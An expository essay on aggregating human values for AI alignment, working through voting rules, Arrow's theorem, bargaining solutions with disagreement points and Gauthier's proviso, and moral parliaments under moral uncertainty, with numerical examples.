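Plurality rule counts first places. The Borda rule gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, and the total equals the number of votes the option wins across its head-to-head comparisons. B, for example, gets 2 × 26 + 53 = 105 points, which is the sum of its 56 votes against A and 49 against C.

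| Option | First places | Borda points | Head-to-head results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 93 | Loses to B 44–56 and to C 49–51 |
| B | 26 | 105 | Beats A 56–44, loses to C 49–51 |
| C | 30 | 102 | Beats A and B, both 51–49 |

A wins under plurality, B wins under Borda, and C is the Condorcet winner. The Borda rule and pairwise comparison would both have chosen B in the earlier example, but here they choose different options. All three methods are again anonymous and formally neutral.

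Each winner has something in its favor. More people rank A first than any other option, though 51 rank it last. Only 21 rank B last, which makes it the natural compromise. C would narrowly win a direct vote against either of the others. If two of the 30 people who rank the options C, B, A swapped their top two, B would become the Condorcet winner instead.

Anonymity and neutrality are not enough to decide between the three winners. Adding more axioms has not settled the choice, because theorists have extended May's theorem in different ways, with different extensions favouring each winner.

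Goodin and List generalise May's conditions to any number of options and show that, if each voter names just one option, plurality is the only rule that meets them. If voters can approve of as many options as they like, the same conditions lead to approval voting. Goodin and List defend plurality only where ballots already limit voters to one option, and agree that more detailed ballots would often be better.

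Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that a voting rule should be able to respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. He proves that only the Borda rule satisfies a condition allowing this along with several axioms that nearly all familiar rules meet. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by adding an axiom that excludes rules that react too sharply to small changes in preferences.

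A result in Holliday and Pacuit (2023), *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, supports choosing C. They add two main axioms to May's. The first is that gaining a voter who ranks an option first should never make that option lose. The second rules out spoilers, which are losing options that cause the defeat of a rival that beats them head to head and would have won without them. With some further technical conditions, and leaving ties aside, these axioms imply that the winner among three options is the one whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. C has no defeats, so it wins here. Both rival rules allow spoilers in this profile. B is a spoiler under plurality, because C would beat A if B were absent, and A is a spoiler under the Borda rule, because C would beat B if A were absent.

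The spoiler axiom is attractive, and some real elections have probably gone wrong because their voting rules violated it, including Florida's 2000 presidential election. But someone who wants a compromise that few people hate may care more about Maskin's condition. Holliday and Pacuit list axiomatic arguments for several other rules and leave open which set of axioms is better.

### Arrow's theorem

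If one rule met every attractive condition, nobody would have to choose between these sets of axioms. Arrow proved in 1951 that there is no such rule. He considered rules that turn people's rankings into a ranking for the group, and asked for five things:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible profile of rankings.
- Ordering: the group's ranking is complete and consistent, so that if A is above B and B above C, then A is above C.
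- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks A against B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on where they put C.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

With three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all five.

The reason is easiest to see for rules that are also anonymous and neutral. If three equal groups of voters have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Independence and anonymity make the group's ranking of each pair depend only on the numbers for and against, and neutrality requires the rule to treat all three pairs the same way. If the rule follows the two thirds, it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, which violates ordering. If it follows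 the one third, it produces the reverse cycle. The rule must therefore rank two options as tied whenever two thirds of voters prefer one and one third prefer the other.

If the three rankings are instead ABC, ACB and BAC, two thirds prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, so A ties with B and B ties with C. A consistent ranking must then tie A with C. But everyone prefers A to C, so the Pareto condition requires A to be above C, which contradicts the tie. Arrow showed that it does not help to drop anonymity and neutrality and require only that there be no dictator.

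Every rule in the example therefore violates some desirable condition. The Borda rule violates independence. In the 100-person profile, it ranks B above C by 105 points to 102. If the 5 people who rank the options B, A, C switch to B, C, A, then C rises to 107 points and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about B and C. Plurality also violates independence. If the 21 people with the ranking B, C, A moved B down one place, C would have 51 first places and overtake A, although nobody had reconsidered A against C.

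Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives but does not guarantee a transitive ordering. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters: 4 rank the options ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so there is no Condorcet winner. If the group votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines the result. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B.

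Ways around the theorem also need a defence. One is to give up universal domain and assume that people's rankings fit a common pattern. Majority cycles cannot occur if everyone sees the responses as lying on a line from A through B to C and likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. The first essay profile fits this pattern, but in the second, 21 people break it by putting the middle option last, perhaps because they would rather have no essay than a hedged one. A designer could hope such people are rare, but she cannot simply leave them out.

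Sen favoured using more information than people's rankings of the options. If the designer can compare how well off different people would be under each option, some rules meet all of Arrow's other conditions. The designer must then decide what makes two people equally well off, which is a question about justice that voting theory doesn't answer. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether it is fair to treat a modest person who is content with cheap food as being as well off as someone whom only caviar will satisfy.

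Some rules can still be better than others, and several sets of axioms single out one rule. But Arrow's theorem means that the designer has to decide which attractive condition to give up, and people who disagree about the essay may well disagree about that too.

### Choosing axioms to suit the context

Conitzer and colleagues think designers should ask which axioms matter for the decision at hand. For example, a condition that stops anyone from gaining by voting under several names is important online but pointless in a faculty meeting where people raise their hands. They also want developers to make aggregation an explicit step in training, so that others can see and question the rule being used.

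Their best example concerns near-copies of an option, called clones. Suppose 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly between the floors, each floor gets 26 per cent of first choices, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent. This is unlikely to happen with restaurants, but a language model that produces several candidate answers to one question may well produce two that are almost the same.

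Under the Borda rule, clones can help an option. Suppose 60 people prefer writing the essay to declining and 40 prefer declining. If there is also a second refusal, worded a little worse, which everyone ranks just below the first, writing gets 120 points, the better refusal gets 60 + 80 = 140, and the worse one gets 40, so the refusal that lost by 60 to 40 now wins. This is a practical worry because, as Conitzer and colleagues note, some standard ways of training models on human feedback implicitly use the Borda rule.

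This partly answers the regress argument, whose third premise was that neither logic nor non-moral fact shows which procedure is right. The case for clone independence relies mainly on a fact about how language models produce answers, and on the thought that nobody's values should win because of duplicates. The 40 and the 60 could both accept that. Clone independence also rules out plurality and Borda in the 100-person profile. Two well-known rules that satisfy it both choose C there: instant run-off, the elimination method from the first essay example, and ranked pairs, which follows the head-to-head results and breaks any cycle by discarding the narrowest majorities.

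But they choose different winners for the 23 voters. Instant run-off drops C, which has only 6 first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs discards that one-vote majority and chooses B. A designer needs another axiom to decide between them, and it may be harder to find one that everybody accepts.

Axioms that suit the context can also conflict. Conitzer and colleagues describe three evaluators who score an answer out of 10. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. If the system takes the average, she can lower the score from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If it takes the median, the score is 6 either way. The median therefore seems safer where people might exaggerate, but a sincere 0 from someone who found the answer appalling would have no more effect than an exaggerated one. Choosing between the two means deciding whether it is worse to reward exaggeration or to overlook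 a serious objection, and knowing how the system works will not settle that.

Even anonymity is open to debate. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a developer might give more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to people who copy one another's opinions. This is reasonable if the question is whether an answer contains a factual error. If the question is about assisted dying, someone would have to decide who counts as experienced, and the people given less weight would have good grounds to object.

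The fourth premise of the regress argument, that whoever chooses a procedure makes a value judgment, therefore still holds under the axiomatic method, but the method makes that judgment much easier to examine. A person who wanted A can find out that she lost because the designer cared about spoilers and clones, and can argue about whether those things matter. She may still reject the axioms. As Grossi puts it, "no axiom can really be considered unquestionable". Her objection will be harder to answer if the designer chose the axioms after seeing the votes, because by then anyone can calculate which response each axiom favours, and an argument about spoilers can easily become another argument about the essay.

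## Bargaining solutions and the choice of a starting point

People who cannot agree on the axioms for a voting rule could bargain instead. Each party then only has to judge, by its own values, whether it would do better with an agreement than without one.

Suppose a secular school network and a religious one want an AI tutor that neither can afford alone. They disagree about how the tutor should handle ten topics, such as sexual ethics and the origin of life. A network gets 1 point for each topic the tutor handles its way, and they can split a topic, for example by year group. Without an agreement there is no tutor and both get 0. They might settle on five topics each. Each network would still think the tutor was wrong about the other five, but both would have a reason to sign.

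Philosophers have been interested in this idea since 1954, when Richard Braithwaite used the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining to argue for a particular solution to a fair division problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), he thought game theory might transform moral philosophy as statistics had transformed the social sciences.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing AI alignment on agreements of this kind. The people with a stake in each type of system would negotiate the standards it should follow, so a self-driving car and a chatbot would follow different ones. The case for this is mainly practical. Largely self-interested actors could accept such a scheme because each stands to gain, and a few standards are easier to negotiate than every detail of a system's behaviour.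 If talks fail, the parties can often run separate systems and lose only the benefits of cooperating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is dangerous when one party's system seriously harms other people, though they hope the parties would at least agree on minimal safety standards.

Bargaining is a serious reply to the regress argument because it gives each party a reason to agree that depends on that party's own values. But both networks would gain from any split that gives each of them something, so they cannot choose a split on the basis of mutual gain alone. They also have to know what would happen without an agreement before they can tell what counts as a gain.

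### Three ways to divide the gains

Let u1 and u2 be what the two parties get from an agreement, and d1 and d2 what they would get without one. There are three main bargaining solutions:

- The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, (u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2).
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. If m1 and m2 are the most that each could get from any agreement acceptable to the other, it selects the best agreement for which (u1 − d1)/(m1 − d1) = (u2 − d2)/(m2 − d2).
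- The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two gains, which usually makes them equal.

The utilitarian rule maximises u1 + u2. This sum does not depend on the disagreement point, so the rule can leave a party worse off than it would be with no agreement.

All four rules treat the parties alike, and each picks an agreement that can't be changed to help one party without hurting the other. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares the rules on three further conditions. The next table gives that comparison, with one correction.

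| Condition | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling one party's points leaves the agreement unchanged | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Removing agreements that nobody chose leaves the agreement unchanged | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody loses when new agreements become possible | No | Only if each party's best possible gain stays the same | Yes | No |

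The correction concerns the last condition, which Stastny and colleagues list the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as meeting without restriction.

For the school networks, all three bargaining solutions give (5, 5). The utilitarian rule does not distinguish between the splits, since each adds up to 10.

The first condition matters because points have no natural unit. Suppose the secular network reports 2 points per topic instead of 1, although it cares as much as before. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still give each network five topics. The egalitarian solution gives both networks 6.67 points, so the secular network gets only 3.33 topics. The utilitarian rule gives the secular network all ten topics.

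The second and third conditions separate Nash from Kalai-Smorodinsky. If each topic is again worth 1 point, but a law stops the tutor from following the religious network's approach on more than five topics, the points in each feasible agreement still add up to 10, but the religious network can't get more than 5. The Nash solution is still (5, 5), because that agreement is still available and still has the highest product, 25. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each side the same share of its best possible outcome, which is now 10 for the secular network and 5 for the religious network. Each gets two thirds, so the result is about (6.67, 3.33). If the government then repealed the law, the secular network would drop back to 5, which is why the table has a qualified answer for Kalai-Smorodinsky.

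The two solutions therefore imply different moral views on whether losing possibilities weakens a party's claim. On the Nash view, the religious network's claim to the remaining five topics is as strong as before, because it would not have received more than five anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky view bases a party's claim on what it could have hoped for, so the law also reduces the religious network's share by 1.67 topics.

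In this version, Nash may seem fairer. But the same numbers also describe a religious network that is free to ask for all ten topics and cares about only five of them. Then (5, 5) gives it everything it wants while the secular network gives up half of what it wants, and it seems fairer for each to get two thirds. Someone could reasonably prefer Nash in one story and Kalai-Smorodinsky in the other. But each formula gives the same result in both stories, because it uses only the points, and the points are identical.

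### Harsanyi's theorem and comparing people

Many AI researchers would rather have a system add up everyone's preferences and maximise the total. Their usual theoretical argument is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set it out, it assumes that:

- each person has consistent preferences among gambles, so that a utility function can represent them and she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility;
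- the AI system's preferences are consistent in the same way;
- everyone agrees on the probabilities;
- if everyone prefers one gamble to another, so does the system.

The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones, U = w1U1 + w2U2 + … + wnUn, with fixed weights.

The school networks illustrate why. Let P give the secular network all ten topics, Q give the religious network all ten, and R give them five each. A coin toss between P and Q is worth an expected 5 to each network, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and R. If the system respects this shared indifference, it must value R as much as the coin toss, which it values halfway between P and Q. The same argument with other odds shows that the system's utility must change at a constant rate as topics pass from one network to the other, as a weighted sum does.

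With equal weights, this system would be indifferent between giving each network five topics and giving one network all ten. People who care how the total is divided will find that hard to accept. They can avoid this conclusion by denying that a group's decisions must meet the consistency standards that apply to an individual's gambles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that rational individuals need not meet those standards either.

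The theorem also leaves the weights open. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who had the same chance of turning out to be each person, but equal weights mean little unless everyone's utility is on the same scale. A person's choices between gambles fit a utility function running from 0 to 1 and one running from 0 to 100 equally well, so someone has to decide how two people's scales compare before adding their utilities.

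Comparing how much something matters to different people is sometimes easy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of one person who would find a mask inconvenient and another who would become severely ill if the first did not wear one. It is much harder to compare a religious parent's distress at one lesson with a secular parent's distress at another, and utility theory does not supply the answer. They also raise the practical objections that working out what everyone prefers and then finding the best plan for all of humanity may be computationally intractable, and that no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has the incentives to make it impartial.

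### Ranking policies without comparing people

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) looks for a method that does not depend on the scale of anyone's rewards. It studies systems that act repeatedly in a changing environment. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and each person's reward function determines how good she thinks each policy is. If the system maximises the sum of the rewards, doubling one person's rewards can change the policy it adopts, even though her ranking of the policies stays the same.

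Rankings avoid this, but there are far too many policies to list. Alamdari and colleagues therefore represent each policy as a point in a geometric shape, according to how often it would lead the system to take each action in each situation. A person's rank for a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies she likes less, which doesn't depend on the units she uses for her rewards. The system can then choose the policy with the highest total rank, as the Borda rule does, or the one whose lowest rank across people is highest.

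The second method, called max-quantile, has a proven guarantee. However many people there are, some policy has a rank of at least 1/e (about 0.37) for all of them. The guarantee is modest, since a policy at the exact centre of the shape achieves it without any information about what people want. Max-quantile may do much better on real problems.

In one test, Alamdari and colleagues simulated a system that could inspect one of five warehouses at a time. Each of five simulated people cared about a different warehouse, and they put their losses on different scales. The researchers then rescaled each person's results so that her worst policy scored 0 and her best scored 1, and measured inequality with the Gini index, on which 0 is perfect equality. When the system maximised the sum of rewards, the index was 0.44 and the system almost ignored one person. Maximising the lowest reward produced an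 index of 0.29, and the max-quantile method produced 0.02.

This is good evidence that arbitrary scales can do real damage, but weaker evidence that ranks remove the need to compare people. The rescaling behind the inequality figures is itself a comparison, because it treats the distance from worst to best as equally important for everyone, whether the issue is a ruined business or a slight annoyance. Alamdari and colleagues also suggest breaking ties between policies that do equally well on rank by choosing the one with the highest total reward, which would bring back summed rewards.

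Measuring by volume also requires choosing how to describe the system's possible actions. Suppose one person wants an assistant to write one-sided essays and another wants it to decline, and a policy is the share of requests the assistant accepts. Max-quantile sets the share at 50 per cent. Suppose the designer then adds a second way of declining, worded differently, that both people think is exactly as good as the first. Policies that mostly decline now fill more of the volume, and max-quantile cuts the share to about 29 per cent. Near-copies caused the same problem for the Borda rule, and the designer who lists the actions may not notice it.

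### What happens without an agreement

Even parties that agree on every axiom can disagree about the starting point. Suppose no law limits the tutor, and the secular network could build a smaller one alone, worth 4 points to itself and nothing to the religious network. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (4, 0), so an agreement worth 10 points now creates only 6 points of gain. The Nash solution gives each network 3 of these, which moves the result from (5, 5) to (7, 3). The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions also give (7, 3), so in this example the starting point, not the choice among these three solutions, decides who gets two of the ten topics.

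The two networks can find out what each could build alone. People negotiating over the values of a widely used AI system have no such obvious starting point, and several seem plausible. The choice can affect the outcome, because under all three solutions a party that would do well without an agreement usually gets more from reaching one.

| Starting point | What happens if talks fail | Whom it favours |
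|---|---|---|
| The status quo | Present systems, laws and ownership continue | Companies and users who already like how present systems behave |
| No system | Nobody builds it | People who expect little benefit from AI or want it to do less |
| The strongest developer acts alone | One company or government builds it to suit itself | That developer, its backers and anyone who shares its values |
| A lottery over whose values rule | Chance selects one group to decide everything | Groups with good odds, and people who could live with most outcomes |

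The status quo, which looks like the least controversial starting point, can be changed before talks begin. For example, a developer that releases a system the week before changes what happens if the talks fail. If the starting point is instead a world with no AI system, the people who need AI most are under pressure to accept poor terms. A patient waiting for a treatment that AI might help to find would accept almost any terms, while someone who thinks the world is better without such systems can hold out for better ones.

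A lottery favours large religions and nations if the odds follow numbers of people, and small movements if every outlook gets the same chance. It may also leave nothing to negotiate. If a coin toss decides which school network controls all ten topics, each network expects 5 points, and no agreement can give both more. With odds of 70 to 30, they expect 7 and 3 points, so whoever sets the odds decides the outcome. Bargaining helps only if both prefer some compromise to the gamble, for example because both would hate to lose everything.

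The parties could bargain over which of these to use, but that bargain would need a starting point too.

The same question arises in efforts to automate bargaining. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should approximate the agreement that everyone affected would reach with full information and unlimited time. Real negotiation is the most accurate method, but it is slow and resource-intensive. A system could instead simulate the negotiation or follow a rule that stands in for past agreements. They argue that it should choose among these methods by weighing accuracy against the resources each requires.

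Levine and colleagues tested this idea on four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when nobody can reach her. In half of the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on these cases. Models that simulated a bargain were nearly perfect on all of them and used the most computation. Models that first decided which method to use came out in between.

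The results show that models can follow such instructions and that quick methods have drawbacks, but they do not establish that the agreements are fair, because Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and set the correct answers by the contractualist ideal.

In their formal version, a system chooses the method with the highest expected Nash product minus the cost of using it. They measure each person's gain from a "non-cooperative baseline" without specifying what that is, and one of their examples suggests that much depends on it. A town bans noise after 10 pm, but all the neighbours have agreed to a New Year's Eve party. A system that treats the ban as a substitute for the neighbours' agreement would therefore allow the party. This takes the ban as the starting point, so the hosts need the neighbours' consent. If the starting point were a right to make noise, the neighbours would have to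 offer the hosts something in return for a quiet night.

Subtracting a cost also brings back the problem of scale that the Nash solution was supposed to avoid. Suppose a simple rule achieves a product of 20 at a cost of 1, and a simulated bargain achieves 25 at a cost of 8. The simple rule scores higher, 19 to 17. Doubling the scale of one person's utility doubles both products but not the costs, and the simulated bargain then scores higher, 42 to 39. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their idea precise, so this objection does not refute the idea, but a developer who used the formula would have to choose a scale for each person's utility.

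### Threats and Gauthier's proviso

Because the result depends on the starting point, a common complaint about bargaining is that it rewards power. In the tutor example, the secular network got two extra topics because it was rich enough to build something alone. It can also gain from a threat. Suppose it has no tutor of its own but could hire away the religious network's best teachers. The religious network would then lose 4 points and the secular network 2. If both sides treat this as what happens without an agreement, the disagreement point is (−2, −4), and the Nash solution adds 8 points to each side, giving (6, 4). The secular network gains a topic by threatening something that would hurt both sides.

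A powerful AI developer could do far better. If it would get 4 points by acting alone and everyone else would lose 4 as a result, the disagreement point is (4, −4) and the developer gets 9 of the 10 points. Everyone else gains by signing, since 1 is better than −4, but that doesn't make the agreement fair. Lehning writes in *Right Constraints?* that any unfairness in the initial position is likely to pass through the bargaining process into the outcome.

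The philosopher David Gauthier tried to deal with this by putting a moral limit on what people may bring into the bargaining. In *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986), he rejected two earlier starting points. The economist James Buchanan had started from the outcome of non-cooperative interaction, which can include whatever people have taken from each other. Harsanyi had started from the threat point, where each side does what would most strengthen its bargaining position. Gauthier instead proposed a "proviso", adapted from John Locke by way of Robert Nozick, that forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's. Anything they could get only by violating the proviso does not count as theirs when the bargaining begins.

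This removes the threat against the teachers and returns the school networks to (5, 5). If the secular network can build its own tutor without making the religious network worse off, it keeps that advantage and the result is still (7, 3). The developer's result depends on how it would earn its 4 points. If it can earn them only by harming others, it loses both the points and the threat, and the bargain again starts at (0, 0).

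To apply the proviso, people have to agree on what counts as worsening. Suppose a developer trains a model on novelists' books and then sells a product that reduces the novelists' income. The novelists are worse off than if the developer had never existed. The developer could reply that it has only competed with them, as other writers do. Choosing between these descriptions requires a theory of property, which the parties often disagree about. The proviso also sets only the starting point. Hardin (2009) points out in *Bargaining for Justice* that Gauthier's theory of what comes next covers only the gains from cooperation. It therefore gives little help to animals or future people, who have nothing to offer in return.

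The harder question is why the stronger party should accept the proviso. Gauthier wanted to show that rational people would, even without prior moral commitments. He argued that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, entrenched history or differences in technology, which undermine the equal rationality that an impartial morality needs. This argument is fairly good for parties whose fortunes may change, but weaker for a developer with a lasting technical lead, which might be able to keep an unfair arrangement stable for a long time. If such a developer accepted (5, 5) when it could have had 9, it would probably do so because it thought the threat was wrong, which is a moral judgment made before the bargaining started.

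Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this question open. They suggest that a fair agreement may only need to benefit everyone relative to an "originally fair bargaining position", or that it may also need reasons that people can offer one another as equals. They lean towards the second, more demanding view.

Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains makes the smallest proportional gain as large as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* explains that it gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for two parties but can differ for three or more. So people who accept the proviso and think proportional gains are what matter may still need to choose between the two rules.

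### Agents that bargain by different norms

Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when the parties haven't made these choices together. They imagine two companies that each train and release an AI system to negotiate for them, without coordinating. In their simplest example, each system picks one of two options, B or S. If both pick B, the first system gets a payoff of 4 and the second gets 1. If both pick S, each gets 2. If they pick differently, both get nothing.

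A different principle supports each option. B has the higher total, 5 against 4, while S is better for the worse-off system. A shared coin toss between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the Nash product. Suppose one company trains its system to maximise the total and the other to help the worse-off party. The first system picks B, the second picks S, and both get nothing, even though each company chose a respectable idea of fairness.

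The researchers trained agents to play repeated versions of this game and three others. Two of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma, had a single obvious way to cooperate, and agents that hadn't trained together usually cooperated. The other two had several outcomes that looked fair. In those games, agents with the same principle did slightly worse with new partners than with the partners they had trained with, and agents with different principles did much worse. In one game, some agents treated a partner's attempt to follow another fair principle as cheating and punished it.

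More flexible agents did better. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable principles and let it switch when its partner seemed to be following a different one. In the simple game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no principle in common. But an agent willing either to maximise the total or to reduce inequality always ended up reducing inequality when its partner would accept nothing else. A company that expects to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to build an inflexible one, and if two companies do this, their agents may again fail to cooperate.

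These were small two-player games in which the agents knew each other's rewards, so they show how bargaining can break down, but not how often it would with current AI systems. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might discuss the axioms behind the bargaining solutions and agree on a principle. They also describe higher-order norms, which tell an agent when to switch from one principle to another, but two companies could also train their agents on different higher-order norms.

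## Moral parliaments and the weight of each moral view

Voting and bargaining give influence to people or groups. A designer might worry that neither the number of people who hold a view nor their bargaining power has much to do with whether the view is right. She could instead give influence to moral theories, each in proportion to how likely it is to be correct. This would be neutral in the sense that no theory gets more weight than the evidence supports.

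Philosophers developed the moral parliament for a single person who is unsure what morality requires. Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006 and published a short sketch in 2009, and Newberry and Ord (2021) set it out more formally in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, or how confident she is that it is true, and she does what the delegates decide. Newberry and Ord call the parliament a "value-neutral crucible" for compromise.

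In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also count the welfare of pigs but not of clams, 10 count all animals, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong. The 40 have little at stake, while the other 60 strongly oppose the pie and 10 of them strongly oppose the clams. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, which nobody strongly opposes. They can't prove this, because their example doesn't quantify how much each theory has at stake.

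### Three theories and one request

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how to fast for ten days. The assistant can (X) answer in full, (Y) answer with warnings, or (Z) decline. The next table gives invented scores for how strongly three moral theories support each response.

| Theory | Credence | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Respect personal freedom | 40% | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2. Prevent harm | 35% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
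| 3. Act as a good friend would | 25% | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The simplest method is to follow the most credible theory, which gives X. This ignores the other 60 per cent of the designer's credence and how much is at stake. The designer would choose an option that ranks slightly higher on a theory with 51 per cent credence, even if that option is catastrophic according to a theory with 49 per cent credence.

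The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the same credence-weighted sum as in the content-moderation example:

- X: 0.40 × 10 = 4.0
- Y: 0.40 × 5 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.6
- Z: 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.5

Y wins. It also wins in a parliament of 100 delegates who compare the options two at a time, beating X by 60 to 40 and Z by 65 to 35.

### Comparing the scales of different theories

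The weighted sum treats a point from one theory as worth the same as a point from another. If the designer doubles all of theory 2's scores, the theory still ranks the options the same way, but Y now gets 8.7 and Z gets 9.0, so the assistant declines. If she instead multiplies theory 1's scores by 2.5, X wins with 10.0 against 9.6 for Y. She can therefore make any of the three options win without changing the credences.

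We can easily compare two kinds of utilitarianism that differ only about animals, using human welfare as a common unit. But a theory that adds up welfare and one that absolutely forbids eating pork have no obvious common unit.

One solution is to give every theory's scores the same range, as the table does with 0 to 10. This is meant to give the theories equal influence, but it ignores differences in how much is at stake, as the rescaling of people's rewards did in the warehouse test. It can also make the result depend on options that nobody would choose.

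Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrate this with a grant-maker who is torn between a theory that counts all animals and one that counts only humans. The two theories score his options as follows.

| Grant | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
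| Painful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he has equal credence in the theories and rescales each one's scores to run from 0 to 1. Without the rat experiments, disease eradication wins with 0.7, against 0.5 for each of the other two. Adding the experiments shrinks the gaps between the other grants under the first theory, and cash transfers then beat disease eradication by 0.93 to 0.91. So a proposal he would never fund changes which grant he funds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that he can avoid this by setting the range using only the options that no other option beats on both theories. That is a sensible repair, but he still has to decide that fairness between theories requires an equal range.

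Without any such limit, an improbable theory can determine the result, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose the designer gives 1 per cent credence to a theory that scores X at 1,000 and the other responses at 0, and slightly reduces the other credences to compensate. X's weighted average rises from 4.0 to nearly 14, and X wins easily.

A moral parliament keeps a theory with 1 per cent credence from dominating, because the theory gets only 1 per cent of the delegates however large its scores. But majority voting among delegates, as among people, can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead suggesting that some such drawback is hard to avoid. He showed that every way of handling uncertainty is too reckless about small chances of enormous stakes, too timid about them, or inconsistent in how it ranks options.

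### Counting and splitting theories

Theory 1 might be two theories, one based on a right to information and the other on the value of making one's own choices. If the designer lists them separately and gives each 20 per cent, theory 2 becomes the most credible. Following the most credible theory then gives Z instead of X, even though she has only changed how she lists the theories.

Newberry and Ord describe a worse case. Someone is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10 per cent confident in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets 9 per cent, so egoism is her most credible theory. She may therefore have to do something she is 90 per cent sure is wrong.

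This is a good reason to reject the method. The weighted sum and the parliament do not have this fault, because two theories with the same scores and 20 per cent each together count for as much as one theory with those scores and 40 per cent.

But splitting can still affect how a designer sets the credences. Suppose she has no idea how credible the theories are and gives equal weight to each one on her list. With the original three, the weighted sum picks Y. If she lists four versions of theory 1, X wins by 6.7 to 6.0. A designer who relies on equal weights therefore has to decide which differences between theories are large enough to count. Theories that philosophers have studied closely will also tend to have more versions.

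### How the delegates decide

The 100 delegates have the same rankings, in the same numbers, as the 100 people in the first essay example. So X again wins on first choices, Z in a run-off and Y in pairwise comparison.

Newberry and Ord tentatively recommend proportional chances voting. Each delegate votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small group of delegates then affects the odds, so the other delegates have a reason to bargain with them.

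Without any deals, X has a 40 per cent chance of winning, Z 35 and Y 25. This lottery has an expected score of 5.25 under theory 1, 5.0 under theory 2 and 5.3 under theory 3. Suppose 29 of theory 1's delegates and all of theory 2's agree to join theory 3's delegates in voting for Y. Y then has 89 votes and X has 11, and the expected scores rise to 5.55, 5.34 and 8.9 respectively, so all the delegates have a reason to accept.

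To keep a person from acting on an option with very little support, Newberry and Ord add a trick that Bostrom also used. The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. In this example, Y wins if the delegates make the deal and X wins if they don't. By making the deal, theory 1's delegates give up a certain win for an 11 per cent chance that does not exist. This is harmless when the delegates are imaginary, but if they represented groups of real people, theory 1's supporters would have a serious complaint.

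Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the vote with a version of the Nash bargaining solution. They raise each theory's gain over the disagreement point to the power of its credence, and choose the option, or lottery over options, with the highest product:

(u1 − d1)^0.40 × (u2 − d2)^0.35 × (u3 − d3)^0.25

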